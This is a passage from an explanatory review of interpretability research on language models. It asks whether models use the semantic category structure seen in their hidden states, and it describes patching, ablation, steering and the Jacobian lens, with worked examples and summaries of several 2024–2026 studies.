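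There is no good estimate yet of how far the layer where a category peaks moves as a model grows. The comparisons that vary only size don't measure where categories such as animals and vehicles form in a language model, and those that come closest to measuring the depth at which meaning appears vary other things as well.

Size affects how quickly the layers settle during training. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) compared the output of each attention and feed-forward block during training with its final output, in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. After 20% of training, the average similarity (CKA) in the largest model was 0.8 for feed-forward blocks and 0.7 for attention blocks, compared with about 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models.

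Early layers settled first at every size, but in the smaller models the later layers kept changing until near the end of training. A peak in the last quarter of a very small model's layers may therefore depend more on when training stopped than the same peak in a larger model would.

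## Does the model use the structure that is measured?

Models use at least some of the measured structure. Researchers have pushed hidden states towards a category of animals in models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the models often then named an animal from that category. Pushing hidden states along other directions has had little or no effect on what a model did, even though those directions are easy to read from the hidden states. Pandey and colleagues did not test their clusters in this way.

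### Three ways to change a hidden state

Researchers can replace a hidden state with one from another prompt (patching), remove one direction from it (ablation) or add a direction to it (steering). They then run the remaining layers as usual and compare the new output with the original.

Take the prompts "The cat needed more" and "The car needed more" in GPT-2 Small. The likely next words are "food" for the first and "fuel" for the second. To patch at layer 6, a researcher would:

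1. Run the car prompt and save the vector for "car" after layer 6.
2. Run the cat prompt as far as layer 6 and replace the vector for "cat" with the saved one.
3. Run layers 7 to 12 and record the probabilities of "food" and "fuel".

If the later layers use what this vector contains about the word, "fuel" should become more likely and "food" less likely. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

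| Run | "food" | "fuel" | Natural log of fuel/food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat prompt | 30% | 2% | −2.71 |
| Car prompt | 1% | 25% | 3.22 |
| Cat prompt with the patch | 10% | 12% | 0.18 |

The patch moves the log ratio 49% of the way from the cat prompt's value to the car prompt's. The shift may be partial because the vectors for "needed" and "more" already received information about the cat in layers 1 to 6, and the patch doesn't change those vectors.

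Any large change could disturb the output, so the researcher needs a control. The patch amounts to adding the difference between the "car" and "cat" vectors, so the control can add a random vector of the same length. If the researcher tries 99 random vectors and none moves the ratio as far towards "fuel" as the patch does, the p-value is 1/100.

A random direction is a weak control, though, because in 768 dimensions its squared overlap with any given direction averages 1/768, so it overlaps very little with the directions the model uses. The difference between the vectors of two unrelated words, scaled to the same length, is a stricter control.

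The patch also replaces everything about "cat", not only its category. Patching in "dog" should leave "food" ahead if the category is what matters. Steering can test the category more directly. The researcher computes the direction $u$ from the centre of many animal words to the centre of many vehicle words, leaving out "cat" and "car", and adds it to the vector for "cat":

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

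A positive $\alpha$ should favour "fuel". In the car prompt, a negative $\alpha$ should favour "food".

Ablation removes the part of the vector that lies along $u$, where $u$ has length 1:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Right after this step, the centres of the animals and the vehicles coincide by construction, so the researcher has to look for an effect in later layers or in the output. Ablation can also move vectors much further than necessary. If the animals average 10 along $u$ and the vehicles 12, ablation shifts the two groups by an average of 10 and 12 to remove a difference of 2. Setting every vector's value along $u$ to 11 would remove the same difference with much smaller shifts.

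After a direction is removed, later layers may write it back. To prevent this, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes its direction at three points in every layer. As a control, it also removes a direction that had failed an earlier check. If removing the control direction also changed the model's behaviour, the cause would probably be general disruption.

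*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing the direction for one type of moral concern from OLMo-2 7B damaged text about that concern more than text about others. The paper describes this result as preliminary. It did not remove a random direction for comparison, so even this selective effect is hard to interpret.

### Why the layer of greatest separation may not be the best place to intervene

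In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) ran ablations for 17 concepts in each of 29 models (493 combinations) and measured how much of the separation remained at the last layer. Henry had already divided each separation curve into regions around its peaks. Removing a concept's direction just past these regions reduced the final separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. These averages exclude 21 combinations, mostly from two GPT-2 models, in which ablation did not reduce the separation at all.

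The layer where the curve peaks is not necessarily the best one to ablate, because later layers keep adding differences in new directions. The cosine between a concept's direction at the start of a region and its direction at the end averaged 0.285. If two groups differ along the later direction, removing the earlier direction reduces the squared distance between their centres by only 0.285², or 8%. Later layers can also rebuild the difference from other directions or other tokens.

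In 341 of the 493 combinations, ablating just past the regions reduced the final separation more than ablating at the peaks. Henry had proposed that this was because the direction had settled by that depth. An early control seemed to support this, since ablating the chosen layers had the larger effect in 361 of 382 cases. But that control compared ablation at an average of 2.57 layers with ablation at only one, which was usually shallower. When Henry matched the number and depth of the layers, ablating the chosen layers had the larger effect in 263 of 493 cases (53%), about what chance would give.

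The original advantage therefore probably comes from depth alone. An ablation near the end leaves fewer layers to rebuild the difference before the measurement.

These experiments measure separation, not the model's output. Henry examined next-token predictions in a pilot on 28 models. Removing a concept's direction had a specific effect on the predictions in 27 models, but removing it at the separation peak worked no better than removing it at matched control layers. This suggests that the models use these directions, but that the peak is a poor guide to where they use them.

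Two of the three models that Pandey and colleagues studied gave odd results in Henry's tests. In GPT-2 Small, ablating just past the regions increased the final separation for 12 of the 17 concepts, possibly because ablation also removes a large component that all the vectors share. The next normalisation step would then enlarge the remaining differences. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chosen layers did better than randomly placed ones for only 6 of the 17 concepts.

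### The Jacobian lens

Patching, ablation and steering test one change at a time. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates the effect of every direction at a layer at once.

Suppose a researcher nudges one token's hidden state at layer $l$ by a very small amount. The final hidden states of that token and the later ones move slightly in response, roughly in proportion to the nudge. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this movement. The lens averages it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of a token $t$ and the same or a later token $t'$:

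$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $J_l$ by the model's output matrix $W_U$ turns the movement into changes in token scores. Each row of $W_U J_l$ is a direction at layer $l$ that tends to make one token more likely, either immediately or later in the text. The logit lens is the special case where $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which is a reasonable approximation in the last few layers but a poor one in earlier layers.

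In the cat example, the researcher could multiply the direction from animals to vehicles by $W_U J_6$ to predict whether steering will raise the score of "fuel". The prediction could be wrong because the lens is an average over a thousand unrelated prompts. If the direction raises the score of "fuel" only after words like "needed more", its average effect could be close to zero.

The Anthropic researchers tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much larger than the models in the small-model studies. They asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in its hidden states, and the answer changed from soccer to rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the five most likely outputs in 88% of trials. Some success is unsurprising, because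 the lens selects directions by their effect on the output.

Another experiment is more directly relevant to distance measures. The researchers recorded the hidden state after a request to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split the result into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, with a change of the same length, succeeded in 5%.

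If small models are similar to Claude, distances between their hidden states mostly reflect components that have little influence on which concept the model names. Those components may still matter for other things, since Claude could write fluently and parse its input when the researchers suppressed the lens directions.

### How far a nudge travels in open models

In *J-space, open models*, Elie applied the same measurement to open models, including the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. Elie cautions that an AI model, Fable, suggested some of the experiments, ran them almost autonomously and wrote the article. Elie is not an expert in the field and warns that the designs may not make sense to someone who is. The results are best treated as leads for others to check.

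In six models, at most a quarter of a nudge's immediate effect reached the output at the next token, and 3–6% did for nudges in the deepest layers. The effect on later tokens dropped sharply at about 60–70% of the depth, probably because few layers remain after that point for attention to carry the change forward.

If GPT-2 Small behaves the same way, patching "cat" in a late layer would barely change the prediction after "more", even if earlier layers had used its category. Pandey and colleagues report category peaks at 75% to 86% of the depth, which is also past this drop. Clusters that deep could still affect the word right after the animal, but would influence the rest of the text much less.

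A second run with longer texts changed one of the findings. In texts of 128 tokens, the effect of a nudge to a middle layer of Qwen seemed to last. It was 56% as large 96 tokens later as it was 12 tokens later. In texts of 4,096 tokens, it was only 26% as large. The short texts had distorted the first estimate because only their earliest tokens have another token 96 places later.

### Steering towards a category of animals

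In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) used Jacobian lenses to steer models towards a category. They asked Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models tended to name several related animals in a row, such as sea animals, before switching to another group.

The researchers waited until a model had named two animals from the same category, then pushed its hidden state towards a different category. They pushed either along the average of the lens directions for animals in the target category, such as "shark" and "dolphin", or along the direction for a single label, such as "water". In most models, the push was half as long as a typical hidden state at that layer. A trial succeeded if the next animal the model named belonged to the target category.

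In Gemma-2-9B, pushing towards the animals' names worked in up to 68% of trials, at layer 40 of 42. This is weak evidence that the model uses categories, because a push so close to the output directly raises the scores of those names and could work even in a model that did not group animals.

The label results are more informative because the push favoured the word "water", but the model named an animal that lives there. Steering with labels succeeded 45% of the time at layer 32 of the same model, Gemma-2-9B, and the method worked best in the middle or mid-to-late layers of most models. Ordinary switching can't explain the 45%, because without steering the model switched category only 29% of the time, even counting all possible targets together. Layer 32 is at 76% of the model's depth, within the range where Pandey and colleagues found their category peaks, although the models and methods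 differ.

In a second experiment, also with a random-direction control, the researchers steered the decision to switch categories without choosing the new category. They trained a classifier on hidden states to predict whether the next animal would come from a new category, and tested it on categories absent from its training data so that it could not rely on the names of particular categories. Steering Gemma-2-9B along the classifier's direction at layer 26 raised the switch rate from 29% to 70%, and steering it the opposite way lowered the rate to 7%.

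At the most effective layers, results in all five models differed clearly from those for random pushes of the same length. Llama-3.1-8B responded less to pushes against switching.

Repetition may explain part of the drop in switching. In the published example of a list with few switches, the first 21 animals include "cow" and "goat" four times each. Counting only animals the model had not already named would show how much of the drop remains.

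These experiments show that later layers respond to the directions, but not how much the models rely on them in ordinary use. A push half as long as the hidden state may produce vectors that no normal prompt would. Ablation would help test for that reliance. If removing the "water" direction while the model wrote an ordinary list of animals made sea animals rarer without affecting farm animals, the model must have been using that direction.

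### A readable direction that did not change the choice

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested Gemma 3 4B on a distinction from behavioural economics. People take different risks after a loss depending on whether it is still open, as when a share they own has fallen in price, or settled, as when they have sold that share. The researchers compared the model's hidden states for 756 matched pairs of prompts, where one prompt described an outcome as open and the other described the same outcome as settled. The average difference at layer 18 gave a direction that also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts.

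They then added this direction to the final token's vector while the model answered 648 prompts about betting or investing, choosing a stake between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. If the model used the direction for these choices, adding it with opposite signs should have had opposite effects. Instead, the average stake rose by 11.80 francs at a strength of −50 and by 7.24 francs at +50. The median change was zero at every strength from −50 to +150, for both stakes and risk levels.

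The amount of the direction in a prompt's hidden state initially seemed to predict the stake, with an increase of one standard deviation associated with a stake 84 francs higher. Controlling for features such as the topic and the amount of money reduced the difference to 5 francs, and it was no longer statistically significant.

They also tested whether steering could change a more direct answer, by asking the model to label each outcome as open or settled. It answered "settled" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% at a steering strength of +100 and 12.0% at −100. These changes are in the predicted directions but small, and some prompts contained the instructions twice by mistake.

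Without steering, the model labelled only 52% of the outcomes correctly, barely better than guessing, even though its hidden states separated the two types. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers sorted user requests into eight classes by whether each one needed outside information, some processing or an action such as a booking. Probes identified the correct class for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests. The models did substantially worse when asked to name the class after seeing four examples.

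Simple wording cues are unlikely to explain the probes' success, because the probes beat the best text-only classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points on 220 requests with misleading wording. But the comparison with the models' own answers is uneven. The probes were trained on 1,600 requests labelled using the researchers' definitions, including a rule that "find a hotel" does not count as an action even if the user means to book one. The models were given four examples, which may not be enough to convey such rules.

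A researcher could test whether a model uses this information when it chooses a tool by steering it along the probe's direction for outside information and counting how often it then calls a search tool.

### What a failed intervention rules out

Walsh and Barkett's result is evidence against a large, consistent effect of this direction on these choices at layer 18 and the strengths they tested. It doesn't rule out that Gemma uses the distinction between open and settled outcomes.

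The push may have been too weak. Leckie and colleagues scaled their push to the length of the hidden states, whereas a fixed strength of 150 could be tiny compared with the hidden states of a Gemma 3 model. Jeong got invalid numbers from Gemma-3-1B, which suggests that its values can exceed the 16-bit limit of about 65,500. A weak push could also explain the small changes in the labelling task.

Layer 18 may be the wrong place, or the model may use a different direction or several directions together. Henry found something like this in Gemma-2, where removing a single direction had little effect but patching whole states transferred the concept almost completely.

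Patching could help separate these explanations here too. In one of two matched prompts, the researcher would replace the final token's whole vector at layer 18 with the vector from the other prompt. If the stake moved towards the other prompt's stake, this vector would contain information that the model uses, and the steering must have been too weak or missed the relevant directions. If only patches at later layers moved the stake, the final token's vector would probably not yet contain that information at layer 18. If both prompts led to the same stake without any intervention, the test could not detect use of the distinction at any layer, and the researcher would need a different task.
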